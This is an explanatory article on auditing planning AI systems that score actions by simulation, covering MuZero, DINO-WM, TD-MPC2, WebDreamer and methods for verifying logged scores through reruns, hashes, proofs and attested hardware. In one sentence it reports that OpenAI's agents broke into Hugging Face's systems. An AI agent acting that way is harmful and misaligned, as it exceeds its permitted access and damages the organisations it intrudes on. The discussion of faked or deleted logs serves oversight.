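# Auditing how planning AI systems score actions by simulation

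## What planning systems simulate, and what an auditor can ask

Some AI systems choose actions by simulation. They predict where each of several actions would lead, score each prediction, and take the action with the best score. The predictions come from a *world model*, the part of the system that computes what follows from a situation and an action. Engineers usually train it on recorded experience instead of writing its rules by hand. *K-PWM* (2026), a paper on world models for control, cites David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber for an influential version of the idea, which combined compressed images, a predictive model and a controller that picks the actions.

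A planning system can record a score for every option it compared, including those it rejected. An *auditor*, meaning anyone outside the system who checks its scores, can examine these records. They are unusual evidence because most of the events behind the scores never happened.

### A robot with three routes

For example, a warehouse robot might have to carry a crate to a packing station. It can take the main aisle, a longer route behind the racks, or a shortcut across the loading bay, where a forklift is working. Before the robot moves, its software simulates ten seconds of driving along each route. Its designers have set a *reward*, a number that scores each step: minus 1 for every second on the way and minus 100 for touching anything.

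Ten simulated seconds on the main aisle pass without incident and subtract 10 points. The software estimates eight more seconds to the station, so the route scores −18. The route behind the racks is also without incident but leaves fourteen seconds to go, so it scores −24. The loading bay would leave only five, but the robot and the forklift occupy the same spot in the sixth simulated second, and the penalty lowers the score to −115. The robot takes the main aisle because it has the highest score.

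This example contains most of the field's vocabulary. A *state* describes the situation at one moment (where the robot, the crate, the forklift and the people are), and an *action* is what the robot does next, say one second of wheel commands. Each simulated drive is a *rollout*, a sequence of states that the world model produces for a given sequence of actions. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) reserves the word "trajectory" for what happens in the real environment, which is useful when comparing simulated and real sequences. The *horizon* is the number of steps a rollout looks ahead, here ten. A *value function* is a learned estimate of the total reward still to come after the rollout ends, here −8, −14 and −5 in the three cases. The *planner* is the search procedure that proposes candidates, simulates them with the world model and selects one. The *score* is the number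 a candidate gets based on its rollouts. Some systems use a *cost* instead, where lower is better, and many shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which the example leaves out.

A real robot starts from camera images rather than a list of positions. In the general scheme that Oh sets out, an encoder compresses each observation into a *latent state*, a vector of numbers, while a second, running vector carries forward information from earlier observations. A dynamics model then predicts successive latent states without new images. It usually assigns probabilities to a range of possible next states, so two simulations of the same route can differ. A decoder can turn the latent states back into pictures, but Oh treats this as a design choice because some planners don't need pictures. Such a planner represents the forklift in the loading bay, if at all, only as a pattern in a list of numbers.

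### Planning and reacting

Many AI systems don't simulate actions before choosing one. A purely reactive robot has only a *policy*, a rule that maps a situation to an action, such as an image to a wheel command. It has no rejected routes or scores for them. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has proposed a design that includes both kinds of behaviour. In VentureBeat's account, its "Mode 1" links perception directly to action, while the slower "Mode 2" uses the world model. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes six modules, including separate ones for perception, the world model, cost and the actor. A design with separate parts should be easier to audit, since each can be tested by itself.

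A system that has a world model does not necessarily plan. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) points out that a world model is not a controller until it is coupled to planning or another way of making decisions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, says that a world model's predictions may feed a planner but may also be used to train a policy through imagined experience. A policy trained this way can later act without simulating anything, and then there are no scores for its individual decisions.

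The term "world model" has also broadened. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, count at least six different things called world models, from models of how an environment responds to actions to generators of plausible video. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) excludes models that only produce convincing footage. An auditor would do well to be equally strict and first ask whether the system computes a prediction for each candidate action and uses it to choose.

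### Where planners are in use

MuZero, a DeepMind program that Oh takes as a representative planning design, plays the board games Go, chess and shogi by searching through possible futures in a model it learned from its own games. In robotics and driving, systems use simulation because trying actions in the real world is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. The robotics systems that Yu and colleagues survey are research systems, tested in simulators and on real robots. Several use a world model to plan, and others use one to rank or improve policies.

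Software agents are the newest area for this kind of planning. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews *text world models*, which take a situation and a candidate action and predict the web page, terminal output, program reply or user's answer that would follow. An agent can use these predictions to compare several clicks before making one. Li and colleagues state that many agents built on language models still work reactively, choosing a link or patching a file with no explicit model of what comes next. Text world models are attractive to an auditor because their predicted states are sentences, records or code that a person can read, though the predictions can be wrong.

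Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun left Meta to found AMI, a company that builds world models, and that investors put about $1 billion into its seed round.

### Five questions about a score

Suppose the robot's log gives the main aisle −18 and the loading bay −115. What would an auditor want to know?

An auditor can ask whether the score was computed as recorded. The −18 should have come from the world model installed at the time, run on that morning's camera images before the robot moved. It could instead have come from an older version of the software or a different input, or a later process could have filled it in.

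An auditor can also ask what the simulated states represent. In the example above, we said the planner rejected the loading bay because it predicted a collision, but what it computed was a latent state followed by a large negative reward. That latent state may encode a forklift, or a patch of floor where forklifts often stood in the training data. One way to find out is to use a *probe*, a small model trained to read a property out of the latent vector.

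An auditor can ask whether the simulation decided the action. The system might propose the main aisle every morning out of learned habit, with too little search time to change that choice, or a separate safety rule might bar the loading bay outright. In either case, the scores would be genuine but would not explain the choice.

Anyone with a stopwatch can check the prediction for the main aisle against reality, but the prediction for the loading bay can't be checked this way because the robot never went there. What counts as a good enough match depends on the job. In *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026) argue that repetitive warehouse picking needs accurate predicted states above all, whereas a robot under water or in space benefits more from a model that gets the effects of its actions right.

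An auditor can also ask whether the score reflects what people care about. This robot's score counts only seconds and contacts, so a route that makes three packers jump aside receives no extra penalty. The robot could therefore be dangerous even if all its predictions were correct.

A good result on one of these questions is weak evidence of a good result on the others. Gaggar and colleagues divide a planning robot into perception, dynamics, reward and planner, and they treat clear reconstructed images, success at the task and accurate dynamics as independent achievements. Yu and colleagues find that researchers repeatedly offer inadequate evidence, such as realistic video, for the claim that a model is fit for making decisions. Auditors could make the same mistake by verifying the arithmetic of a score and then reporting that the score is trustworthy.

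### What the auditor can get at

How many of the questions an auditor can answer depends on which of four kinds of access the operator provides. With access only to behaviour, the auditor can set up situations and watch what the robot does. With logs, the auditor can also see the recorded candidates, rollouts and scores. With weights (the learned numbers inside the model) and code, the auditor can run the system and alter it. With an environment that can be reset, the auditor can try different actions from the same starting point.

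| Question | Behaviour only | Logs | Weights and code | Resettable environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed as recorded? | No | Only whether the entries are consistent | Yes, by rerunning a saved decision | Adds nothing |
| What do the states represent? | No | Only if the log keeps readable states | Yes, with probes | Supplies known situations for testing probes |
| Did the simulation decide? | Weak hints | Whether the best-scored action was taken | Yes, by changing predictions and rerunning | Adds little |
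| Does it match reality? | No predictions to compare | For actions taken | Supplies new predictions | For rejected actions too |
| Does it reward the right things? | Bad results, cause unclear | Which outcomes scored well | What the reward counts | Full results of high-scoring plans |

One kind of access does not substitute for another. An auditor who has every weight and line of code still cannot tell whether the forklift would have moved. With a perfect test hall but no logs, an auditor has nothing to compare the test results with. Rerunning a decision requires both the code and the saved inputs.

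The resettable environment is the hardest to provide, because a real warehouse, for example, can't be returned to an exact earlier state. Gaggar and colleagues concede that their own test, which compares slightly different actions from an identical starting state, works only in simulation for this reason. An auditor can use a simulated warehouse instead, but then has to show that it resembles the real one. Logs can sometimes replace resets if they contain all the information that was available to the controller and enough examples of the alternative actions.

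The published categories of auditor access were designed for systems other than planners. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access (inputs and outputs), grey-box access (some internal values), white-box access (everything inside) and outside-the-box access (documents, data, code, internal test results). *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box" differently, for an investigator who has logs and action traces but none of the model's internals. For a planner, the two meanings of "grey-box" overlap because a full log of rollouts is a log of internal values. Listing what the auditor has is therefore safer than using one of these labels.

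### How much access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue for deeper access, partly because an auditor cannot study a system's components separately from outside. If the robot hits a rack, an auditor cannot tell from its behaviour alone whether the world model mispredicted, the reward left out racks or the planner never tried a better route. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because its results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Casper's argument does not remove that advantage, but the scores are internal, so an auditor cannot examine them until someone discloses them.

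In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the target model they could see, how many queries they could make and how large they could be. Data and computing power mattered more than access for estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently, but access was decisive for catching a developer who reports a model's answer to a *different* input. The second task closely resembles checking whether a score was computed as recorded. The targets in that task were 1,500 small classifiers, so the result is only suggestive for planners, but it is what one would expect, because more queries do not help much when the doubt is about where an answer came from. Access also had diminishing returns. In detecting lies by language models, letting the auditor see the first hidden layer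 was crucial, and further layers added little.

Outside auditors tend to have the least access and little time. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) says outside researchers often rely on black-box access, while internal teams may see everything. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access and on what terms. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of systems with several components, found that nearly 75% took an internal approach. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

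Auditors' access may remain limited even after a serious incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

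Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At the lowest level, auditors accept most of the company's statements without verifying them, at an estimated cost of very roughly $300,000 to $600,000. At the next level, estimated at $1 million or more, auditors reproduce a sample of internal tests and confirm that the model under audit is the one in use. A claim that a planner's recorded score is genuine needs at least this second level of assurance.

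Some evidence will be gone, whatever resources the auditor has. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that a model's internal values exist only briefly and that operators rarely save them. The rollout with the forklift lasted a fraction of a second. Unless the robot's software wrote it to disk, along with the input and the model version, the auditor will have only its score of −115.

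## How a candidate action gets its score

The loading bay's score of −115 is the sum of −110 from the simulation and −5 from the value function, which estimates the part of the trip the robot's software didn't simulate. The main aisle and the route behind the racks each lost 10 points in simulation, so the whole difference between their scores of −18 and −24 comes from the value function. An auditor can therefore use the world model to find out why the robot avoided the forklift, but not why it preferred the aisle to the racks.

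Real planners combine simulation and learned estimates in different ways. Some compute several numbers for each action, any of which could be taken as its score.

### Tree search in MuZero

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's MuZero, which consists of three learned functions. The representation function encodes recent observations as a latent state. Its input is the last eight board positions in Go, and the last 32 screen images with the actions that led to them in Atari video games. The dynamics function takes a latent state and a possible move, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction function takes a latent state and returns a value for that state and a probability for each move. This probability, called the move's *prior*, measures how promising the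 move looks before any search.

DeepMind trained the three functions together to match the rewards, values and move choices from MuZero's own games. The training doesn't require a latent state to correspond to a real board. MuZero checks whether moves are legal only at the root of the tree, the current position. Deeper down, it relies on the network having learned to give illegal moves a low prior, and the search can continue past the end of the game. An illegal move deep in a saved tree therefore doesn't indicate a bug.

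The search builds the tree one node at a time. For every move at every node, it stores the number of visits, the mean value, the prior, the predicted reward and the next latent state. Each pass through the tree, which Schrittwieser and colleagues call a simulation, has three stages.

*Selection.* Starting at the root, the program follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

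until it reaches a move it has not tried. Q is the mean value of the move so far, P is its prior and N is its number of visits. The total counts the visits to all moves at that node. The second term is large for moves with a high prior and few visits, so it steers the search towards options it has neglected. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly, by about 0.04 over 800 simulations. To keep the two terms comparable, MuZero rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest values in the tree so far.

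In the expansion step, the program runs the dynamics function once for the untried move and the prediction function once for the resulting state, then adds that state to the tree.

In the backup step, the program carries the new state's value back along the path, adding the predicted rewards collected on the way and discounting amounts further in the future more heavily. It then averages the result into the Q of each move on the path. Suppose a path is three moves long, with predicted rewards of 0, 1 and 0 and a value of 5 at the end. With the Atari discount of 0.997 per step, the path is worth 0.997 + 4.955, or about 5.95. Only about 1 of this is predicted reward, and the rest is the learned value.

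MuZero repeats these stages 800 times per move in board games and 50 times in Atari. In board games no reward arrives before the game ends, so Q is mostly an average of learned values, and a logged "simulated value of 0.55" for a move usually doesn't reflect any simulated win or loss. The simulation still matters a great deal, because it determines which states the value function evaluates. A move that looks good at first may look bad four moves later, and the average will fall as the search reaches those later states.

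### Which number is the score?

Suppose MuZero has run ten simulations through three possible moves. With c = 1.25, and leaving out the rescaling, the numbers at the root might be:

| Move | Prior | Visits | Mean value (Q) | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.339 | 0.839 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.296 | 0.846 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.198 | 0.398 |

For move A, the second term is 1.25 × 0.6 × 3.16 / 7, where 3.16 is the square root of ten. Move B has the highest sum, so the next simulation goes to B. But if the search stops here and the program picks the most visited move, it plays A.

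Visit counts determine the score because MuZero's search outputs a recommendation proportional to them. The mean values, Q, only influence which actions the search visits. An auditor who took either Q or the sum to be the score would conclude that the program had rejected its own best move, and would report a fault when the program had worked as designed.

Relying on visits makes some sense because B's lead rests on only three simulations. If the next one returns 0.35, B's mean value falls to (3 × 0.55 + 0.35) / 4 = 0.50, its sum drops to 0.749, and A's sum rises to 0.855 because the total number of visits has gone up. The search then returns to A. However, A's six visits are partly a product of its prior, which was twice as high as B's. A visit count therefore reflects both the simulation results and the network's prior.

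While generating training data for Atari, MuZero picks its action at random, with probabilities proportional to the visit counts raised to the power 1/T, so it does not always play the most visited move. Schrittwieser and colleagues lowered T, called the temperature, from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25 as training went on. In the example, the program would play B 30% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 6% of the time at 0.25. If a log shows that the program played B, an auditor needs the temperature and the random draw to tell whether anything went wrong.

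### The cross-entropy method

Tree search works well when there is a list of moves to try. A robot arm can move each joint by any amount, so it has no such list. Many planners in robotics therefore sample whole sequences of actions instead, commonly with the *cross-entropy method*.

DINO-WM (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is a world model that plans in this way. It takes a picture of the desired result as its goal. DINOv2, an image encoder used unchanged, turns both the current image and the goal image into latent states. Each state describes 196 patches of the image with 384 numbers per patch, or 75,264 numbers in all. The planner looks for actions whose predicted final state is as close as possible to the goal state.

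The released planner has the following settings, according to Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*:

1. Draw 300 action sequences from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Each sequence has 25 actions.
2. Run each sequence through the world model, which predicts one latent state for every five actions.
3. Compute the cost of each sequence, which is the squared distance between its last predicted state and the goal state.
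4. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, and refit the mean and spread of the distribution to them.
5. Repeat from step 1 with the new distribution, for 30 rounds in total, and return the mean.

For example, suppose a plan is a single number, the distance to drive, and the goal is 1.0 metre ahead. The planner draws −1.2, −0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5. If the world model predicts that the robot ends up exactly where it is told to go, the plans' scores, which are their squared distances from the goal, are 4.84, 1.69, 0.36, 0.01 and 0.25. The planner keeps the two plans with the lowest scores, 0.9 and 1.5, and centres the next round of draws on their mean, 1.2.

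If the search stopped there, it would return 1.2. The planner never sampled that number, and its cost of 0.04 is worse than the best sample's 0.01. A full-size planner can also return a plan it never sampled, because it computes the final mean after scoring the last batch. Unless the software runs one more simulation on that mean, the log will contain scores for the 30 sequences that were averaged but not for the plan the robot carries out. The average of good plans can be a bad plan. If half of the best sequences pass a pallet on the left and half on the right, a robot following their mean will hit the pallet. Repeated rounds tend to settle on one side, but an auditor should not assume that they have.

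DINO-WM's cost is the squared distance between a plan's simulated final state and the goal image, each encoded as a list of 75,264 numbers. It contains no value function or reward, but it still depends on learning because the encoder determines what counts as close. The distance has no natural unit, so a cost of 0.3 can't be translated into centimetres or damage, and the cost is useful mainly for ranking plans that share a goal image. The states along the way don't enter the cost, so two plans with the same predicted ending score the same even if one of them knocks something over. Tian and colleagues found that long searches can lower the predicted cost while making the executed plan worse.

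Robots rarely carry out a whole plan. Under *model predictive control*, the usual arrangement, the robot executes the first few actions, takes a new image and searches again. Zhou and colleagues found that this raised the success rate from 74% to 96% on a task called Wall, where the system steers through a door between two rooms, and from 86% to 90% on a task of pushing a T-shaped block. But each plan's score still depends on a final state that the robot won't reach by that plan, because the next search replaces the later actions.

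An auditor also needs to know how large the search was, because the number of rejected candidates in the log depends on it. The released planner simulates 9,000 sequences per search, while Zhou and colleagues timed theirs at 100 sequences and ten rounds, which took 53 seconds on one graphics processor. They also tried gradient descent, which starts with one sequence and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the cost. This variant would be a poor subject for an audit because it never compares separate options, so there are no rejected candidates to log. It also solved only 28% of the block-pushing problems, against 86% for the cross-entropy method without replanning.

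### MPPI and the value at the end of a rollout

The cross-entropy method counts all 30 surviving sequences equally, while *model predictive path integral control*, or MPPI, gives more weight to the better ones. Suppose the three best candidates, from best to worst, steer by 10, 20 and 40 degrees. The cross-entropy method would move its mean to about 23 degrees. MPPI might give them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which puts the mean at 16. Each candidate's record then also includes its weight, and a candidate with a good score can have little influence if others scored better.

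*Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022) introduced TD-MPC, a planner that uses a version of MPPI that averages only the best rollouts and draws some of its candidates from a learned policy. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes its successor, TD-MPC2, as working the same way, with MPPI guided by a policy. Some of the candidates in such a planner's log are therefore what the system would have done without planning, and labelling them would help an auditor.

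These planners look only a short distance ahead, and a short rollout can't show whether an action pays off later. *TD-MPC2* (2023) deals with this by adding a *terminal value*, which is the value function's estimate for the last predicted state. For a rollout of H steps, the score is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r₍H₋₁₎ + γᴴV

where each r is a predicted reward, γ is the discount factor and V is the terminal value. Take three steps with a reward of 2 each, a discount factor of 0.99 and a terminal value of 50. The rewards contribute 5.94 and the terminal value 48.51, so the value function supplies 89% of the score.

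This percentage can mislead, because each part's effect on the choice depends on how much it differs between candidates. If every candidate gets a terminal value close to 50, the value function contributes most of each score but has almost no effect on the choice. Separating the robot's scores at the start showed that the simulated part ruled out the loading bay and the value function decided between the other two routes.

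The designers of the warehouse robot wrote its reward by hand, but TD-MPC learns its reward function from data. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) describes this reward function as separate from the value function. So the "simulated" part of a TD-MPC score already combines two learned components, one that predicts states and one that assigns rewards to them. The off-road planner in the same paper relies even more on learned value, because it applies the value function to every waypoint along the simulated path, including the last.

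The terminal value can also vary from one run to the next. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) explains that the standard planner has a set of value estimators, picks two at random and averages their estimates. If three estimators gave 40, 50 and 54 for the same state, the terminal value would be 45, 47 or 52, depending on which two were picked. An auditor who reran the decision with the right weights and images could still get a different score, and would need the random seed to know why.

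*TACTIC* (2026), a paper on a robot that handles contact along its whole arm, compares planning with and without a learned terminal value. The robot's planner minimises a cost, so it subtracts a tenth of the learned value from the cost of each rollout. In a maze, the robot succeeded in 6 of 10 trials with the value function and in 2 of 10 without it. Ten trials per version are too few to estimate the size of the benefit, but one would expect some benefit in a maze, where the best route often begins by leading away from the goal.

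### Agents that write out their predictions

Agents that plan with text world models propose several actions, write down what each would lead to, and score the predicted results. These scores are in some ways easier to audit than a distance between latent states.

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes WebDreamer, a web-browsing agent that chooses actions by giving a language model a separate prompt for each of four steps. The model first proposes possible actions, such as clicking a link or typing into a box, and then removes those that are clearly irrelevant. For each remaining action, it describes how the page would change, then rates whether the predicted result completes the user's task, is at least on the right track, or is neither. These ratings count as 1.0, 0.5 and 0. WebDreamer repeats the prediction and the rating several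 times for each action, averages the ratings, and carries out the action with the highest average.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent chooses between clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a search box. "Electronics" has the highest score, 0.8. An average of 0.8 over five ratings could come from three verdicts of "complete" and two of "on track", or from four of "complete" and one of "incorrect". In the first case all five ratings are favorable, but in the second, one marks the click as a mistake. An auditor can tell these cases apart only if the log keeps the individual ratings.

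The rating prompt includes a warning that the predicted changes may not be faithful to the real website, and an instruction to mark implausible predictions as probable failures. A rating of 0 may therefore mean either that the action would not help or that the language model did not believe the prediction. The prompt also includes a request for the reasoning behind each rating, which can show which meaning applies if the reader trusts that reasoning.

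WebDreamer's simulation produces a text, and a language model's judgement of that text determines the entire score, so the simulation's contribution can't be isolated by subtraction. Gu and colleagues tested what the simulation adds by removing it and having the model rate each proposed action directly. This version performed only slightly better than an agent that doesn't plan, and much worse than the full system. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the full system completed 23.6% of tasks on the VisualWebArena benchmark, and the non-planning agent completed 17.6%. These are averages over many tasks, so they don't show that the written prediction affected any particular click.

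Gu and colleagues found that WebDreamer performed best when it predicted a single step ahead, and that performance fell at two and three steps. In longer simulations, the language model tended to invent convenient next actions that the predicted page did not offer. The simulated futures of different actions then all looked roughly right, so their ratings did little to distinguish better actions from worse ones. Coarse ratings also produce ties. When Gu and colleagues checked whether the scores ranked a correct action above wrong ones, they counted a tie as a success, so their figure of 87% of pairs for GPT-4o is an upper limit on how often the scores picked out the better action.

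*SimuRA* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that divides the work differently, between a separate policy, world model and critic. Sailing Lab's page for the project, now called *SiRA*, describes its current steps. An encoder summarises the situation in a sentence or more of ordinary language. The planner then proposes actions, simulates their results and has the critic judge progress towards the goal, after which an "actor" turns the chosen action into a concrete command. Sailing Lab reports task completion up to 124% higher than that of a matched agent that reacts without simulating. The actor's step matters to an auditor because the score applies to an action described in words, such as "filter by price", and the actor may still click the wrong button.

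*Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) has the language model fill in a fixed form at every simulated step, giving the next observation, the immediate reward and whether the task has ended. This is the closest to a conventional planner's record, because it lists the predicted reward separately. In all of these systems, the predictions are only as complete as the prompt requires. WebDreamer describes changes to a page instead of the whole page, so its predictions are hard to understand without the screenshot they refer to. Li and colleagues note that these short descriptions work about as well as full page code for rating actions one step ahead, but degrade fastest over longer horizons.

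DyMo shows that a language-model planner can score an action without writing out the full predicted outcome. In *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, Guo, Domingues and colleagues (2025) trained a Cohere language model both to call software tools and to predict the tools' responses. They tested it on a benchmark in which the response begins with one fixed phrase if the call passes and another if it fails. In their *self-verification sampling*, the model generates several candidate calls and scores each by the probability that its predicted response would begin with the "pass" phrase. The software does not need to generate the rest of the response. The same model acts as policy, world model and value function, because its prediction of the outcome also serves as the score.

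Choosing among 64 candidates in this way raised the success rate from 84.3% to 88.4%. Guo and colleagues also tried a cautious version that refuses a request unless the best call's probability of a pass exceeds 0.92. If the best of three candidates had a probability of 0.88, the ordinary version would run it and the cautious one would refuse. The cautious version refused about 24% of requests with one candidate per request and about 13% with 64. At least 94.5% of the calls it ran were correct. A log of refusals should therefore include the threshold and the number of candidates as well as the scores.

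### What each method leaves behind

| Method | What an auditor can inspect | What else the log needs |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Visits, mean value, prior, predicted reward and next latent state for each move in the tree | Temperature and random draw behind the final choice |
| Cross-entropy method (DINO-WM) | All sampled sequences with their predicted states and costs; mean and spread after each round | Goal image; a separate simulation of the returned mean |
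| MPPI with a terminal value (TD-MPC2) | Sampled sequences with predicted rewards, terminal values and weights | Which candidates came from the policy; which value estimators the planner drew |
| WebDreamer | Proposed actions, written predictions, ratings and stated reasons | Actions removed before simulation; individual ratings; the screenshot |
| Self-verification sampling (DyMo) | Candidate calls and their probabilities of passing | Threshold, if any; the full predicted response |

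Language-model agents are the easiest to log. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) describes most of them as pipelines of prompts in which fixed rules connect the policy, the world model and the evaluation of goals. Everything that passes between stages is text, so an operator can save it without inspecting the model's internals, and the record of a whole decision may fill only a few pages.

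Latent states take up far more storage than action sequences. One search with the released DINO-WM planner produces 9,000 rollouts of five predicted states each. At 75,264 numbers per state and four bytes per number, that is about 13.5 gigabytes for a single decision, and the robot may make another one moments later. If each action consists of two numbers, all 9,000 action sequences fit into less than two megabytes. An operator who saves these sequences with the current image, the goal image and the exact version of the model can recompute the predicted states.

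## Checking that the score was computed as recorded

The most direct way to check whether the robot's software really produced −115 for the loading bay from that morning's images is to run the computation again. An auditor can do much of this check without knowing anything about forklifts, because it concerns a computation.

### Rerunning the decision

To repeat a decision, the auditor needs everything that could have changed its result:

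- **The input.** This means the images as the planner received them, after any cropping or resizing, and the goal. If the world model keeps a running vector, the log has to contain either that vector or all the earlier images.
- **The weights.** A label such as "version 4.2" is weak evidence because an operator can replace the file and keep the label. A *hash* is better. It is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, and changing a single weight changes it.
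- **The planner's starting point.** Planners that search again every few steps often start from the previous plan, which then belongs in the log too.
- **Random seeds and settings,** such as the number of candidates, the number of rounds and the horizon.
- **The software libraries, the type of processor, and the number of rollouts it handled at once.**
- **Search statistics,** such as visit counts, or the mean and spread after each round. A rerun can do without these, but they help an auditor find the point at which it departs from the original.

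A matching rerun shows that these weights and images give −115, but not that the robot's software computed −115 before the robot moved. An operator who had lost the log could create a matching one afterwards by running the same model on the saved images. To rule this out, the operator can send a hash of the log to an outside party every hour. The hash doesn't reveal the log's contents, but it lets the outside party detect any later change to them.

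This also makes spot checks useful. If 5% of the records are false and the auditor picks 60 decisions at random after receiving the hash, there is about a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one false record.

### When an honest record doesn't match

Computers round the numbers in a neural network after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. Adding 1 twice changes nothing, while adding 2 once gives 16,777,218. A graphics processor splits long sums among many small units, and the split can depend on the chip, the library and the number of rollouts in progress. The results of two runs with the same weights and images can therefore differ in their last digits.

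A search can magnify these differences. DINO-WM's planner keeps only the best 30 sequences in each round. If the 30th and 31st have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can swap them, and the next round draws from a slightly different distribution. In MuZero, a swap between two moves with nearly equal scores sends the next simulation down another branch. Two searches that diverge in this way may still reach the same decision, but their logs will differ.

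Parallel search can change the result even without rounding. When several processors search one tree, each picks its next branch using visit counts that the others are still updating. The order in which they finish depends on the machine's workload, so setting the random seed doesn't fix it. A search with a time limit also runs fewer simulations on a busy computer.

An auditor can avoid most of these problems by splitting the check in two. First, the auditor recomputes only the rollouts and scores of the recorded action sequences, which should match the log up to rounding. If the world model draws its next states at random, the log must also contain those draws. Repeating the calculation several times on the operator's hardware shows roughly how large the rounding differences get. Second, the auditor applies the planner's selection rule to the recorded scores and checks that it picks the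 recorded action. A recomputed score of −114.9998 for the loading bay, instead of −115, would not change the planner's choice of the main aisle.

Both parts of the check can succeed even if the operator has deleted a candidate from the log. The auditor may be able to detect the deletion from the search statistics. In the earlier MuZero example, a log without move C would have only nine visits for ten simulations. For planners that sample their candidates, the auditor would need to rerun the sampling from the recorded seeds.

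### Proofs and attested hardware

Rerunning a decision requires the weights, which many companies won't hand over. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets an auditor check a calculation without seeing the weights. The operator first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. For each calculation, the operator then generates a proof that the committed weights turn a given input into a given output, and the auditor checks this proof.

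Generating such a proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself. One search with DINO-WM's released settings involves 45,000 predictions, so even if each proof took one second, proving them all would take 12.5 hours. The operator could instead prove the score of the chosen plan and of a few rejected plans that the auditor picks at random. Many proof systems work with whole numbers, so the operator may have to base the proof on a rounded version of the model, whose scores differ slightly from the ones the robot used.

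*Attested hardware* avoids most of this overhead because the chip runs the model directly. The model runs in a protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, which is designed so that the operator can't read or alter what happens inside. The chip uses a key from the manufacturer to sign a statement of which program it loaded, and the program can add hashes of its weights, input and output. The auditor has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key or broken into the protected area, whereas a zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematical assumptions.

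With either method, the operator could still supply last week's images, though a camera that signs its images would make this harder. Neither method shows that the robot acted on the score, unless the same protected program also sends the wheel commands. Neither shows whether the forklift would really have been in the way.

### Ranking the records

These kinds of evidence differ in how hard they are to fake. A ranking of them comes from a proposal for settling payments between AI agents, by de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*. Both work for Evolutionairy AI, the company behind the proposal. Their six classes would apply to the robot roughly as follows:

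| Class | What it consists of | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | An unverified statement by the acting agent | A text log on the operator's server |
| Signed | The agent's cryptographic signature | A log that the robot signed, so that the operator can't disown it later |
| Witness | The signature of a third party who was present | An auditor's signed record of watching the planner run |
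| Receipt | A signed receipt from an outside system with no stake in the matter | A timestamp service's receipt for the hash of the log |
| Attestation | A statement from a trusted execution environment | The chip's statement of which program and weights it ran |
| Proof | A cryptographic proof of correctness | A proof that the committed weights give −115 |

Each class is stronger than the ones above it, except that witness and receipt are not ranked against each other. A witness confirms having seen an event and a receipt confirms that a system processed something, and de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan see no basis for calling either one stronger.

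Their most useful rule for an auditor is that a record that passes through several hands gets the class of its weakest link, and a verdict gets the class of the weakest piece of evidence behind it. If an operator supplies a flawless zero-knowledge proof of the −115 score, but the only evidence that the images are genuine is the operator's word, then a verdict that the robot's software scored the real loading bay at −115 counts as self-report.

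Under this rule, a verdict that relies on both a witness and a receipt drops to "signed", the strongest class that ranks below both. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan explain that this prevents many weak items from counting as a strong one. That makes sense for a system that releases money automatically, but a human auditor would usually be more confident with two independent records that agree than with either one alone.

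A rerun doesn't fit well into any of the six classes. The auditor learns more about the calculation than they could from a signature, but wasn't present for the original. The scheme allows extra classes, so an auditor could add one for reruns. An even clearer report would state separately how well the evidence supports the calculation, the input and the time.

### Plans that work inside the model

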